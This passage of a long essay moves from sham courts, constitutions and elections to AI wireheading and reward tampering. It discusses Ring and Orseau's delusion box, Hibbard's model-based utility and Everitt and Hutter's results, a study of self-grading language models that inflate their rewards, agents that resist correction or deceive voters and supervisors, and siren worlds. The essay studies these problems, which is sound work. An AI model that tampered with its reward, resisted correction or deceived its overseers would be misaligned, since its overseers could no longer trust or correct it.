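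The technique may stop working once people see through it. In experiments Robert Folger and his colleagues reported in 1979, people who had a say could be more dissatisfied with an unfair outcome than people who had none. If a court always ruled for the landlord, tenants would have many chances to notice, unless each appeared only once and they never discussed their cases with each other.

### Constitutions full of rights

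Governments can also counterfeit human rights by promising them in a constitution and not respecting them. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights in countries' constitutions with how their governments behaved. According to Law's summary, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (I-CONnect, 2012), they covered personal integrity rights, such as freedom from torture, as well as civil and political freedoms and socioeconomic and group rights. Most of their evidence on practice came from a dataset of human rights ratings for 1981 to 2010. For some social rights they had to use cruder measures, such as literacy and life expectancy, which also depend on how rich a country is.

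Countries that promised many rights and failed to uphold them got the lowest scores. Sudan scored lowest, with Zimbabwe just above it. A Ugandan law lecturer had called his country's constitution "an elaborate farce", but Uganda was not among the worst 25. Versteeg told the University of Virginia that only 12.3% of the countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban.

A country that promises little scores fairly well however its government behaves. Suppose, to simplify, that the score counts broken promises. Country A promises ten rights and upholds four of them. Country B promises one right, upholds it, and violates the nine it left out. A has broken six promises and B none, although people in A enjoy more rights. This scoring makes sense in a study of hypocrisy, but if governments were rewarded for their scores, one that tortures could improve its score by deleting the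 ban on torture from its constitution. Some autocracies already have constitutions that openly limit basic rights or leave them out. Law and Versteeg later found that this was more common in monarchies and military regimes than in civilian or party-led dictatorships.

It's less clear whether long lists of rights do harm. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) ran a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, compared countries between 1946 and 2018, and studied Russia's adoption of its 1993 constitution. They found that people see no downside to adding rights, but that new constitutions with many rights are associated with worse protection in practice than those with fewer. A third factor may explain such a pattern. *Three Trends in Constitutional Rights Protection*, a post on the law blog Summary, Judgment, points out that young countries with poor records may write in many rights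 because they aspire to them. Their records could then improve and still be worse than those of old democracies with short lists. Chilton and Versteeg followed countries through a change of constitution, which is better than comparing them at one moment, but governments still choose when to write a constitution and what to put in it.

*Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, by Chilton and Versteeg, presents data suggesting that governments are no more likely to respect constitutional rights where courts are independent. One reason they give is that courts which obstruct politicians too often invite retaliation. If so, an independent judge can truthfully say that a government has broken its constitution's promises and still be unable to make it keep them.

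A sham constitution may also serve purposes other than deception. Frankenberg (2018), in *Authoritarian Constitutionalism*, objects to dismissing such texts as window-dressing, because they have purposes and audiences at home and abroad. Wedeen takes a similar view of the Assad cult. Even if everybody knows that a clause on free speech is false, officials may still learn from it which phrases to use with foreign lenders. The clause remains a counterfeit of free speech, because the journalists are in prison whatever its purpose.

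### Glory among simulated admirers

Glory requires admirers, and rulers have long been able to hire them. The Roman historian Suetonius wrote that Nero recruited more than 5,000 young men to applaud his singing and had them learn different styles of clapping. At Olympia, Nero fell out of his chariot and failed to finish the race, but still received the victor's crown. The applause and the crown depended on his being emperor, just as the praise for Nozick's deceived artist depended on the critics' politeness.

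Software makes it easier to fake admirers. SocialAI, an app that the developer Michael Sayman released in 2024, gives each user a large following made up entirely of chatbots. A user who knows this has no false belief, and may enjoy the replies or find them useful. But suppose a poet thinks a million people read her, when all but three of her readers are programs. She has a counterfeit of fame, because fame consists of being known to many people. Better programs would not change this unless they were conscious and could really admire her poems. It is uncertain whether a machine could do that, and its praise would not settle the question, since its owner could have programmed it to praise anything.

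Real admirers are not enough for glory either. In September 1909 crowds in Copenhagen cheered the explorer Frederick Cook, who said that he had reached the North Pole, and the university gave him an honorary degree. In December the university's experts reported that his records contained no proof. Cook had still been famous, because fame depends only on shared acceptance. If glory means deserved admiration, it also requires that a person did what he is admired for, and the crowds couldn't make that true of Cook. A man who becomes world-famous for eating 60 hot dogs meets both conditions, but anyone who hoped for the glory of Achilles might feel that this man lacks what makes glory worth wanting.

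### Votes and forests in virtual worlds

Running on computers doesn't by itself make the chatbots counterfeit admirers. In *The Virtual and the Real*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and that living in a virtual world can be valuable in much the same way as living outside one. In the French version, *Le virtuel et le réel*, he separates two meanings of "virtual". A virtual tie in an opinion poll is nearly a tie but isn't one, whereas a virtual library is computer-based but still a library, though a virtual kitten probably isn't a kitten.

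Philip Brey, another philosopher, explains why these cases differ. According to the IEET post, he sees an apple as essentially physical. Brey (2014) notes in *The Physical and Social Reality of Virtual Worlds* that a real apple, unlike a virtual one, has weight and mass and can interact physically and chemically with other things. A spirit level only has to show whether a surface is level, which a phone can also do. Brey (2003) writes in *The Social Ontology of Virtual Environments* that money and contracts rest partly on collective agreement, so people can create them in a virtual environment too.

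By this standard, real people who meet in a virtual world can hold a real vote, just as two friends whose avatars meet there can have a real conversation. They need one ballot each and a shared rule that the result binds them. In December 2012, Facebook's users had ballots but no power when the company let them vote on changes that included abolishing such votes. Nearly 670,000 took part, and 88% opposed the changes. Facebook went ahead anyway, because it had promised to treat the result as binding only if 30% of its users, about 300 million people, voted. The same threshold would have made a vote on paper equally ineffective.

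A virtual forest fails for a different reason. It holds no soil, cleans no water and shelters no birds, and users can't change that by agreeing to call it an ecosystem. Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real one because it does the calculating. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, replies that virtual things always implement only some features of their source. The omissions matter little for a calculator, which has one main function, but a lot for a forest. A designer may reproduce the light and the birdsong and leave out the fungi, because no visitor would miss them.

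Champagne (2024) argues against Chalmers that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger, and that virtual reality can't feed a body. Chalmers can accept the point about the tiger. He distinguishes a red rose from a *virtually red* one, which normally produces experiences of red in people wearing a headset, and he would treat a tiger the same way. The disagreement that matters here is about value. A virtual world can plausibly offer friendship and politics as good as those outside, since the people in it are real, but it can't satisfy someone who wants trees that nobody made, because programmers make its trees.

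In *The Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, Fraser (2024) takes a third position, that virtual objects are social objects grounded in the states of a computer. If so, what they are depends partly on how people treat them, as is also true of parliaments.

### When a sham becomes real

For decades, the Soviet republics had parliaments that approved whatever the Communist Party put before them. In early 1990, an independence movement won a competitive election to Lithuania's parliament, the Supreme Soviet, and on 11 March the deputies declared independence. Lithuanians now treated the parliament's decisions as binding, which was a bigger change than any in the institution itself. The Soviet government rejected the declaration and sent troops in January 1991.

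Rights on paper can gain force in a similar way. In January 1977 more than 200 Czechoslovak citizens signed Charter 77, which asked the government to respect human rights agreements it had ratified. The police harassed the signatories and courts jailed several, so the rights were still largely a sham. But its critics had a common standard in the government's own promises, which it could hardly call foreign propaganda.

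In *Democracy and Elections in Africa* (2006), the political scientist Staffan Lindberg argued that elections can become real through repetition. He studied 232 elections in 44 African countries between 1989 and 2003, and found that civil liberties tended to improve as countries held more elections in a row, even flawed ones. Party agents learn to watch a count, judges get used to hearing complaints, and voters come to expect a choice. In Ghana, which fits this account, the opposition boycotted the 1992 parliamentary election, competed in 1996, and won the presidency in 2000.

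Causation could also run the other way, since a country where politics is already becoming more open is more likely to reach its third election, while a coup may end the series elsewhere. Jason Brownlee's *Portents of Pluralism* (2009) examined 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004 and found that autocracies with seriously contested elections were not especially likely to lose power, but that democracy was more likely to follow when they did. Contested elections may therefore prepare a country for democracy without making the ruler more likely to fall.

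*Autocratic Elections* (2017), by Carl Henrik Knutsen, Håvard Mokleiv Nygård and Tore Wig, covers 259 autocracies from 1946 to 2008. Holding an election raised the risk that a regime would collapse soon afterwards, because it gave opponents an occasion to organise. The added risk faded, and the researchers found weaker evidence that elections made autocracies more stable in the long run. Tanzania's experience gives reason not to expect much from repeating elections alone. Its 2025 vote was the seventh multiparty general election in 30 years, and observers still saw officials hand out several ballots to one person.

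Accepting a sham election can make parts of it real, but not all of it. If soldiers, judges and foreign governments all treat the winner as president, he holds the office, signs valid laws and commands the army, but their acceptance doesn't make him the people's choice. A later government can make the same polling stations part of a working democracy by leaving office when it loses. Calling a plantation an ancient forest won't make it one, even after a hundred years, though by then it may have become a good wood.

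The table applies the sorting to Bostrom's list, with pleasure and the wish to make a difference added.

| Ideal | What makes it real | Possible counterfeit | Possible literal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | A feeling | None for the person who feels it, but others may trust a false smile | A wire that gives lifelong pleasure |
| Freedom | Facts about what a person could do if she tried | A locked room whose occupant is happy to stay | Ten colours of the same car |
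| Democracy | Citizens' power to remove rulers, and acceptance of the result | An election that the ruler would have survived however people voted | Honest contests between two parties that pass the same laws |
| Ecological balance | Facts about living things and, on some views, a history | A new plantation that its owner sells as ancient forest | Every species alive in its own enclosure |
| Justice | How the court would have decided on other evidence | A show trial with a fluent confession | An impartial court that applies a cruel law |
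| Human rights | How officials treat people | A long bill of rights in a country with secret prisons | A government that keeps every promise in a constitution that never mentions torture |
| Glory | Real admirers and a real deed | Hired applause, or an expedition that never reached the Pole | Worldwide fame for eating hot dogs |
| Self-development | A person's qualities and how she came by them | A machine-made pianist who claims years of practice | Every admired quality, acquired in an afternoon |
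| Making a difference | What would have happened without the person | A switch with no wire behind it | A switch that starts a machine which does all the work |

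## Goals defined over the world instead of over observations

Most of these ideals depend on facts outside anyone's head, so a designer might try to protect them by giving an AI system a goal about those facts instead of about the signals it receives. Theorists have shown that, under certain assumptions, an agent with such a goal has no reason to fool itself. Those assumptions matter a great deal if the agent's job is to promote free elections.

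### The delusion box

In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving an agent a delusion box, which can rewrite whatever the agent observes. A *reinforcement learner*, an agent built to collect as much reward as possible, receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it could set the box to show the highest reward at every step.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument as a comparison of two bounds. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box, which is less than 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 whenever the box exists, so trying is worth at least P. If it declines, it gets r if the box exists, and the argument generously allows it a perfect 1 if the box doesn't. Declining is therefore worth at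 most rP + 1 − P. The agent is sure to prefer the box when

P > rP + 1 − P, or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r).

Suppose a ministry builds an agent to promote free elections and rewards it with the score that observers give each election. If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent takes the box once P exceeds 0.67. At P = 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.70 and declining it is worth at most 0.65. At P = 0.6, the bounds are 0.60 and 0.70, so they don't settle the choice. If honest work earns 0.9, P must exceed 0.91. But if the box exists, the agent can become almost certain of that by exploring, so earning more from honest work only delays when it takes the box.

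Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about two other agents, although Hibbard notes that these fall short of complete proofs. A goal-seeking agent will use the box if it judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal. An agent that tries to predict its next observation will also use it, because a box that always shows the same picture makes prediction easy. They found one exception, an agent that seeks knowledge by looking for observations it had thought improbable. It has little use for a box whose output it already knows. Hibbard considers this agent too specialised to be a general solution. It would also suit the ministry poorly, because it might learn more from a riot at a polling station than from an orderly vote.

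### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built something like a delusion box into the training of two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models summarised news articles in one sentence, did single-digit arithmetic, or judged whether film reviews were positive. In one version, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In a second, it still graded itself, but an outside measure set the reward. In a third, the outside measure set the reward and the model gave no grade. Training lasted 500 rounds, using 100 examples of each task.

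When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward neared 1.0 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. The accuracy score counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so it can penalise a good summary that uses different words. This makes even 0.20 hard to interpret on its own. But both versions used the same measure, and the model scored much lower when it controlled its own reward.

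Control of the reward explains only part of the inflation. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, but also by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. The models were already overconfident, and rewarding them for high grades made this worse. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks, but difficulty could also explain the pattern. In their formal argument, faking beats honest work by at least 1 − r<sub>task</sub>, where r<sub>task</sub> is the highest reward honest work can get, so a model that already gets most answers right has less to gain. Both explanations are bad news for the ministry, because "free election" is ambiguous and free elections are hard to bring about.

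The experiment supports Ring and Orseau's prediction about agents that pursue a signal. But the researchers let the models set their own grades, so the models didn't have to discover how to tamper with their reward. The experiment also doesn't show that the models understood what they were doing, since this kind of training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Outside grading removed the easiest way to raise the signal, but the outside grade was still an indicator, and a more capable model might find a way to influence it.

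### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard looked for a remedy in his own concern for his dogs. While he was writing, they were out of sight, but he thought they were reasonably happy because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He based this judgment on his mental picture of the house, not on anything he could see or hear. A film on television would not change his judgment, because he would know the film was make-believe.

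His *model-based utility function* works in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then scores what the model implies about the world instead of the observations themselves. Because the agent can't be sure what has happened out of its sight, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | h, q) · u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

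Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible course of hidden events. P(z | h, q) is the probability the model gives to those events, and u<sub>q</sub> is the score for them. Suppose a free election scores 1 and a rigged one scores 0. If the agent thinks an election was free with probability 0.8, the expected score is 0.8.

Suppose the agent then switches on the delusion box, which shows it a favorable report from the observers. The history includes the action of switching on the box, and the model predicts that the box will show a favorable report whether or not the election was free. The report is therefore not evidence about the election, and the score stays at 0.8. This is why Hibbard stresses that the utility function must take account of actions. An agent that considered only its observations could not discount the ones it had produced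 itself.

He also gives two toy examples in which the box does harm. In one, the environment has a switch that the agent can observe directly as long as the box is off. The switch stays as it is for three steps out of four and takes a random position on the fourth. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it leaves the delusion box on, it loses track of the switch and averages only 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

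Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that all such agents behave this way. He also points out that if an environment is fully predictable, an agent that has learned an accurate model of it no longer needs to observe it, so it has no reason to keep its observations accurate. This exception matters little for elections because they are hard to predict.

### The theorem and its condition

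*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates a more general argument with chess. An agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can make its sensors report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board. The remedy is to give the agent a utility of 1 for board positions that are wins and −1 for those that are losses.

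To see why this works, divide each possible state of the world into two parts. Let d be the condition of the agent's sensors, including any tampering, and let w be everything else, including the chessboard. B(w, d | a) is the probability, by the agent's own beliefs, that action a leads to that state. If utility depends only on w, the value of the action is

V(a) = Σ<sub>w,d</sub> B(w, d | a) · u(w) = Σ<sub>w</sub> B(w | a) · u(w).

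For any w, the utility is the same whatever the sensors show, so the probabilities of the different sensor conditions add up and d drops out. The agent therefore can't raise the value of an action by tampering with its sensors. Everitt and Hutter compare the two kinds of agent to people deciding whether to enter Nozick's experience machine. The reward maximiser would enter, while the agent with a goal about the world would not.

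The same calculation applies to the ministry's agent. Suppose it can either train poll workers, which gives the next election a 70% chance of being free, or rewrite the reports it receives, which leaves the chance at 10%.

| Action | Value if the goal is a good report | Value if the goal is a free election |
|---|---|---|
| Train poll workers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite incoming reports | 1 | 0.1 |
| Do both | 1 | 0.7 |

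An agent that pursues free elections will train the poll workers, while one that pursues good reports has no reason to. But the last row shows that the theorem doesn't give the first agent a reason to leave the reports alone. If it acts only once, it is indifferent to whether they are tampered with. In Hibbard's examples, the agent has a reason to leave them alone because it has to plan for later elections and needs to know what went wrong in this one.

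The theorem requires that the goal not depend on the sensors. Everitt and Hutter show why this matters with a utility function that scores each state by the reward the sensors report in it. The function is defined over states of the world, since sensors are part of the world, but an agent that maximises it will tamper with them. The goal of getting election observers to publish a favourable report is similar. The report is also part of the world, and an agent with this goal has reason to perceive it accurately but no reason to care whether the election was free. Defining a goal over the world therefore helps only if the goal concerns the referent, here a free election, instead of an indicator such as the report.

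### Would most agents avoid wireheading?

Tomasik (2014) thinks many agents would avoid wireheading even if nobody designed them to. Simple agents don't know how to do it, although they may stumble on the equivalent of a drug, like a light-seeking robot that stays pressed against a bulb. Sophisticated agents can foresee that fooling themselves would stop them from achieving what they now care about. He thinks an agent's choice depends on whether it evaluates an action by the standards it has before acting or by those it will have afterwards.

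In one of Tomasik's examples, a mother gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and that of her two children a weight of 0.5 each. Suppose an experience machine would raise her happiness by 4 units, but each child would lose 5 units without her. Based on what she knows now, plugging in is worth 4 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −1, so she refuses. If she plugged in anyway, the machine would convince her that the children were thriving, and she would judge the decision a great success.

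Tomasik presents all this as speculation and says he hasn't thought about the problem much. He also says he has heard of real AI systems that wireheaded themselves. The self-grading models partly fit his account of simple learners that stumble on a drug. He expected such learners to get stuck and accomplish little, but Mistral still answered 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. A system can therefore tamper with its reward and still be useful enough that people keep it running.

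### Errors in the world model

An agent that never deceives itself can still be wrong, because it scores the world as its model represents it. If the model is mistaken, the agent will pursue something that isn't there. Hibbard notes that even in his toy world, if random changes happened to occur mostly when the agent took a certain action, it could wrongly learn that the action caused them.

Other people can cause errors on purpose. Suppose the ministry's agent starts with even odds on whether a foreign election was free. It assumes that observers praise 90% of free elections and 30% of unfree ones, so a favourable report raises its estimate to 75%. If the government has learned to stage a clean polling day, observers may praise 90% of unfree elections too. The estimate should then stay at 50%, but the agent still assumes the old rate and raises it to 75%. The agent is in the same position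 as the foreign ministry that judges its success by the number of elections held, except that its goal is for those elections to be free. Everitt and Hutter say their results don't rule out other people wireheading the agent, or the agent wireheading itself by accident.

An agent rewarded for good reports has no reason to question them, but an agent with a goal about the elections themselves has a reason to send someone to count the voters in line. It can correct only the errors it can detect, so if the government controls every source of information, having the better goal won't help.

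### Pointing at the right thing

A designer writes a model-based goal before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard therefore has the designer supply a description, which may include text, images or tables of numbers, and the agent looks for a match in its model. In one of his examples, the agent should score 1 when John Smith is healthy, so it first has to identify John Smith and then work out what his health consists of. Hibbard doesn't specify how the matching works, and he accepts that a description may fit nothing in the model, or several things.

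Chess avoids this difficulty because a designer can write out its rules completely, which nobody can do for free elections. A description that mentions private ballots, rival parties and an honest count also fits the arrangement in which two obedient parties take turns in office. Everitt and Hutter add that an agent may represent the world in a form its designers can't read, as neural networks do, which makes it hard to say which part of the representation the goal should refer to. Tomasik notes that even a more basic distinction, between a human being and inanimate matter, takes a lot of common-sense knowledge to draw.

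One proposed way around this is to let the system learn the concept first and then attach value to it. The designers could show a neural network videos of people talking about free elections, find which neurons respond, and give a high value to whatever activates them. But those neurons might represent people saying "free elections", or people saying it on video. An agent that valued such videos would accurately see that the world contained too few of them and would make more, without any wish to deceive itself.

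Designers could test for this mistake by checking whether the neurons respond to an honest count that nobody describes in those words, and don't respond when a dictator uses the phrase. Such tests can rule out the confusions designers think of, but a capable agent may later come across situations unlike any in the tests, and the concept might apply to them in ways nobody intended.

An agent that starts with the wrong goal may also resist correction. Hibbard proves that a self-modifying agent of a certain kind won't rewrite its own utility function if nothing in the environment can read or alter its program and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every proposed change by its current goal, and a new goal will normally do worse by that standard. This protects bad goals from correction as well as good goals from wireheading. The agent that values videos would judge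 any correction by how many videos would result.

### Learning a goal from evidence the agent can influence

Designers who can't write down a goal can have the agent learn it from people. Everitt and Hutter show that this creates a second opportunity for wireheading, which they again illustrate with chess. The agent doesn't know whether it should avoid losing or try to lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to a loss being worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 either way. Under the agent's current beliefs, losing is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral result.

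But suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. It will then observe a loss followed by a reward of 1, which fits only the view that losing is good. It will become certain of that view, and by its new standard it will have scored 1. Since it can foresee this, it prefers to lose. The agent tampers with the sensor because the reading will determine what it believes its goal to be. It doesn't value the reading for its own sake, since the utility functions in this example depend only on the result of the game.

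An election agent might learn from a citizens' panel which elections count as free. It could ban the opposition, forge the panel's approval, and treat the forgery as evidence that citizens never wanted an opposition. It would only have to change the record of what people said, whereas the AI in Bob's case had to change what Bob wanted.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid actions that the agent expects to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes would be cheating. In symbols, if C(u) is the probability that u is the right utility function, an action is allowed only if

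C(u) = Σ<sub>r</sub> B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

for every u and every state s that the action might lead to. Here r is a reward the agent might observe, and B(r | s) is the probability that it will do so. The equation requires that the agent's beliefs after the reward, averaged over the rewards it expects, equal its beliefs before. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. In the chess example, fixing the sensor breaks the rule, because the agent knows in advance that it will end up certain that losing is good. An honest loss is allowed but is still worth −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral result.

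Everitt and Hutter tested a slightly stricter version in a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings none of these involved delusion. The agent takes only one action in the simulation and in the theory behind it. The method also requires the agent's forecasts of reward to agree with its beliefs about the goal whenever its sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this outside simple cases.

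### Kinds of reward tampering and their remedies

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sorts these problems by what the agent interferes with. The agent can tamper with the information fed to the reward function, as it does with a delusion box. It can also tamper with the function itself, either by rewriting the program or by influencing the feedback that people use to train it. In an election, these correspond to falsifying the count, changing the legal definition of a free vote, and pressuring the judges who interpret it. The paper doesn't count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly chosen function without altering it, as the council did with its ten colours of car.

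In their main example, an agent in a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds but have mistakenly programmed it to value rocks. If it passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both values to 1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues compare four designs that avoid this.

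| Design | What the agent does in the grid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the future by its current reward function, and plans for how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks | Resists correction |
| Judges the future by its current reward function, but plans as if that function would never change | Lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds | Doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or plan for corrections |
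| Treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's input as evidence of it | Goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds | Relies on the designer's assumptions about how people reveal what they want |
| Follows the reward function that the user would have given it if it had behaved in a fixed, safe way | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds and collects them | May ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in that case |

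An agent of the first design doesn't deceive itself, but it keeps pursuing the goal it was given even if that goal is wrong. If the ministry had mistakenly programmed it to maximise the number of elections, it would avoid the officials who wanted to add the word "free". The second design seems better for an ideal whose meaning citizens may want to revise, because it accepts corrections without trying to bring them about. The third and fourth can plan for corrections, which may make them more careful about side effects but also gives them a reason to find out more about what people want. Everitt and colleagues note that this could lead them to interrogate the user by force.

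All four designs depend on assumptions about what the reward function, or the data behind it, can affect. One assumption is that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it influences the world only through the agent's actions. If it isn't private, an agent might change its own reward function to convince others that it would cooperate. A public definition of free elections violates this assumption, because parties read it and adjust their campaigns. An agent could then have a reason to change the definition to influence the parties.

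### Deceiving citizens instead of itself

The theorem about sensors covers the agent's own sensors, which don't affect the calculation because their readings don't change whether an election is free. It doesn't extend to what other people see, because citizens' beliefs influence whether they vote, protest or support a reform, and those decisions change whether an election is free.

Suppose the ministry's agent discovers that officials miscounted the votes in two districts. It expects the next election to be free only if parliament passes a reform. If it publishes the miscount, the governing party will take offence, and the reform will have a 50% chance of passing. If it keeps quiet, the chance is 80%. An agent whose only goal is that the next election be free will conceal the miscount. It will still remember the miscount, and its model of the world will show that citizens don't know about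 it.

The truth is therefore useful to the agent, but not necessarily to anybody else. An accurate model of the world makes deception easier, because it includes an accurate model of the people in it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a company called Omniscience whose AI talks to everyone through a personal device. The AI learns who influences whom, which ideas will spread, and how to win support for public policies. No human can understand its model of society, and the chief executive gives up and tells it to maximise profits. Hibbard warns that people may not notice when such a system is causing their troubles. He treats this as a separate problem from self-delusion, and doesn't claim that model-based utility alone solves it.

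A defender of goals about the world can reply that an election isn't free if somebody has deceived the voters, so an agent that cared about free elections, in the sense most democrats intend, would publish the miscount. This is right, but it assumes that the designers have already made the agent pursue free elections in that sense. Even then, an agent that adds up free elections over many years may deceive voters before one election to secure ten honest ones later. Designers could forbid deception outright instead of letting the agent weigh it against later benefits, but they would then have to define deception and find a way to detect it.

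The agent might also deceive the people who supervise it. They can't see its goal directly, so they have to judge it by its reports, its behaviour and tests of its internal workings. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to appear to grasp an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. An agent with a goal about the world could have a reason to do something similar if it expected its supervisors to correct that goal, but it would block only their view of the object and keep its own clear.

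## Choosing futures by how good they look

Supervisors can choose badly even when nothing is hidden from them. Suppose they ask an AI system for plans, look at the future each plan would produce, and carry out the one they like best. All the instruments work, and the system answers every question truthfully. But because the supervisors choose by what they like, they may pick the plan that benefits most from flaws in their judgment.

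### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, described this danger in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagined a secretly evil AI whose makers allow it only to design future worlds, show them to human inspectors, and supply a plan for bringing about any world the inspectors approve. The AI follows these rules honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show. It will show the inspectors a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides something terrible.

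Armstrong thought he might fall for a future that only looked good. At first the world would look complicated and wrong, with a hint of something more. As he studied it, he would seem to learn what he really valued, and each doubt would eventually give him a new reason to trust it. The suffering would be at a level of detail no human mind could reach. An inspector can check only a small part of a whole world, and the AI has to get only that part right.

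He then removed the AI from the scenario. A siren world is possible whether or not anyone designs it, so an unlimited search for the most attractive world would find it too. Such a search would also find *marketing worlds*, which look good only because the search selected for looks, and in which nobody needs to hide anything. The search keeps whatever impresses the inspector and discards anything that gets in the way.

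*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a language model with three possible outputs. The model produces two of them 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Its reward depends 60% on how acceptable the output is and 40% on an irrelevant feature. Of the two common outputs, the better one earns more, so the reward looks trustworthy. But the rare output earns the most, mainly because of the irrelevant feature, and hard training makes the model produce it more often. This can happen without the model having any intention to deceive.

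### How far to search

Armstrong suspected that good worlds outnumber sirens, because a siren must contain both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. In the comments under his post, he supposed that one world in 10<sup>100</sup> is acceptable and one in 10<sup>120</sup> is a siren or marketing world. The table shows what a random search should find under those assumptions.

| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected |
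|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>100</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| 10<sup>110</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 10<sup>120</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 1 |
| 10<sup>130</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |

A search of 10<sup>110</sup> worlds should find about ten billion acceptable ones, with only a one in ten billion chance of finding a siren. A search of 10<sup>130</sup> worlds finds vastly more acceptable ones, but the inspector picks the best-looking world, which is now a siren.

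One reader suggested taking the first world that passes inspection, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. The chance of choosing a siren is then the share of sirens among the worlds that pass, about one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

Nobody could carry out such a search, since the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The numbers also depend on sirens and marketing worlds being the only bad worlds that pass. If ordinary bad worlds that pass by luck were ten times as common as acceptable ones, the first world to pass would be bad ten times in eleven, and a smaller search wouldn't help. Another reader pointed out that designers are more likely to get an AI's values almost right than exactly right. If worlds run by AIs with almost-right values look like sirens, sirens may not be rare.

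### A democracy arranged for its inspector

Suppose an inspector has a month to study a design for a country. She checks turnout, whether governments lose elections, whether newspapers criticise ministers, whether courts rule against the state, and how citizens talk about their rights. A search has compared a huge number of designs and kept the one she would rate highest. In the chosen design, turnout is 90% and power changes hands every eight years. Each spring the newspapers expose a scandal and a minister resigns. The citizens she interviews are candid, funny and well informed.

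Free citizens would make such a world look worse, because some would be rude to the inspector or tell her that politics bored them. Armstrong argued that a search forced to choose between liberty and the best appearance of liberty will choose the appearance. He compared a world of independently happy people with a world of puppets whose controller can make them seem to feel anything. If an observer scores both worlds on a scale that their makers know, the puppets' controller has the advantage. Armstrong therefore expected that a marketing world would normally have hidden but total control over its inhabitants. That may go too far, since controlling everybody takes effort and could leave traces, but preserving people's freedom doesn't improve a world's score where the inspector can't see the difference.

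Nothing on the inspector's list will reveal that the country is a counterfeit, because the search chose those features to satisfy her. She might notice that it lacks things that any free country has but no visitor admires, such as a by-election with 20% turnout, a party of cranks or a petty strike. But if she adds these to her list, the next search will supply them. A thick conception of democracy would make the list longer, but she would still be the one judging whether the country meets it.

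She would learn more by changing something herself once the design is final. She could have the government plan a road through a town whose residents don't want it, and see whether they can organise, win a vote and stop it. The test works only if the search couldn't have selected designs for passing it, so she has to keep it secret and use a new one each time.

She also needs to find out how many designs the search rejected and what score it used to rank them. A country that came first out of three may look exactly like one that came first out of a trillion, but its appearance is much better evidence that it is good. A search through only three designs was unlikely to find one that looked good because of her mistakes.

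### Whether it helps to ask for less

Armstrong's main remedy was to lower the standard. The inspector would pick at random from all the worlds she thought really great, instead of taking the best-looking one. A reader objected that this does not by itself protect the things she forgot to ask for. The best-looking world is probably not the best one, but it could still be good. Lowering the standard admits some worlds that are actually better and others that are worse. If how good a world looks to her is her best estimate of how good it is, the best-looking world is still her best choice.

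Armstrong replied that resources are limited, so the world with the most B has probably diverted effort from A. If A is apples and B is bananas, he argued, a world that grows as many bananas as it can will probably have no room left for apples.

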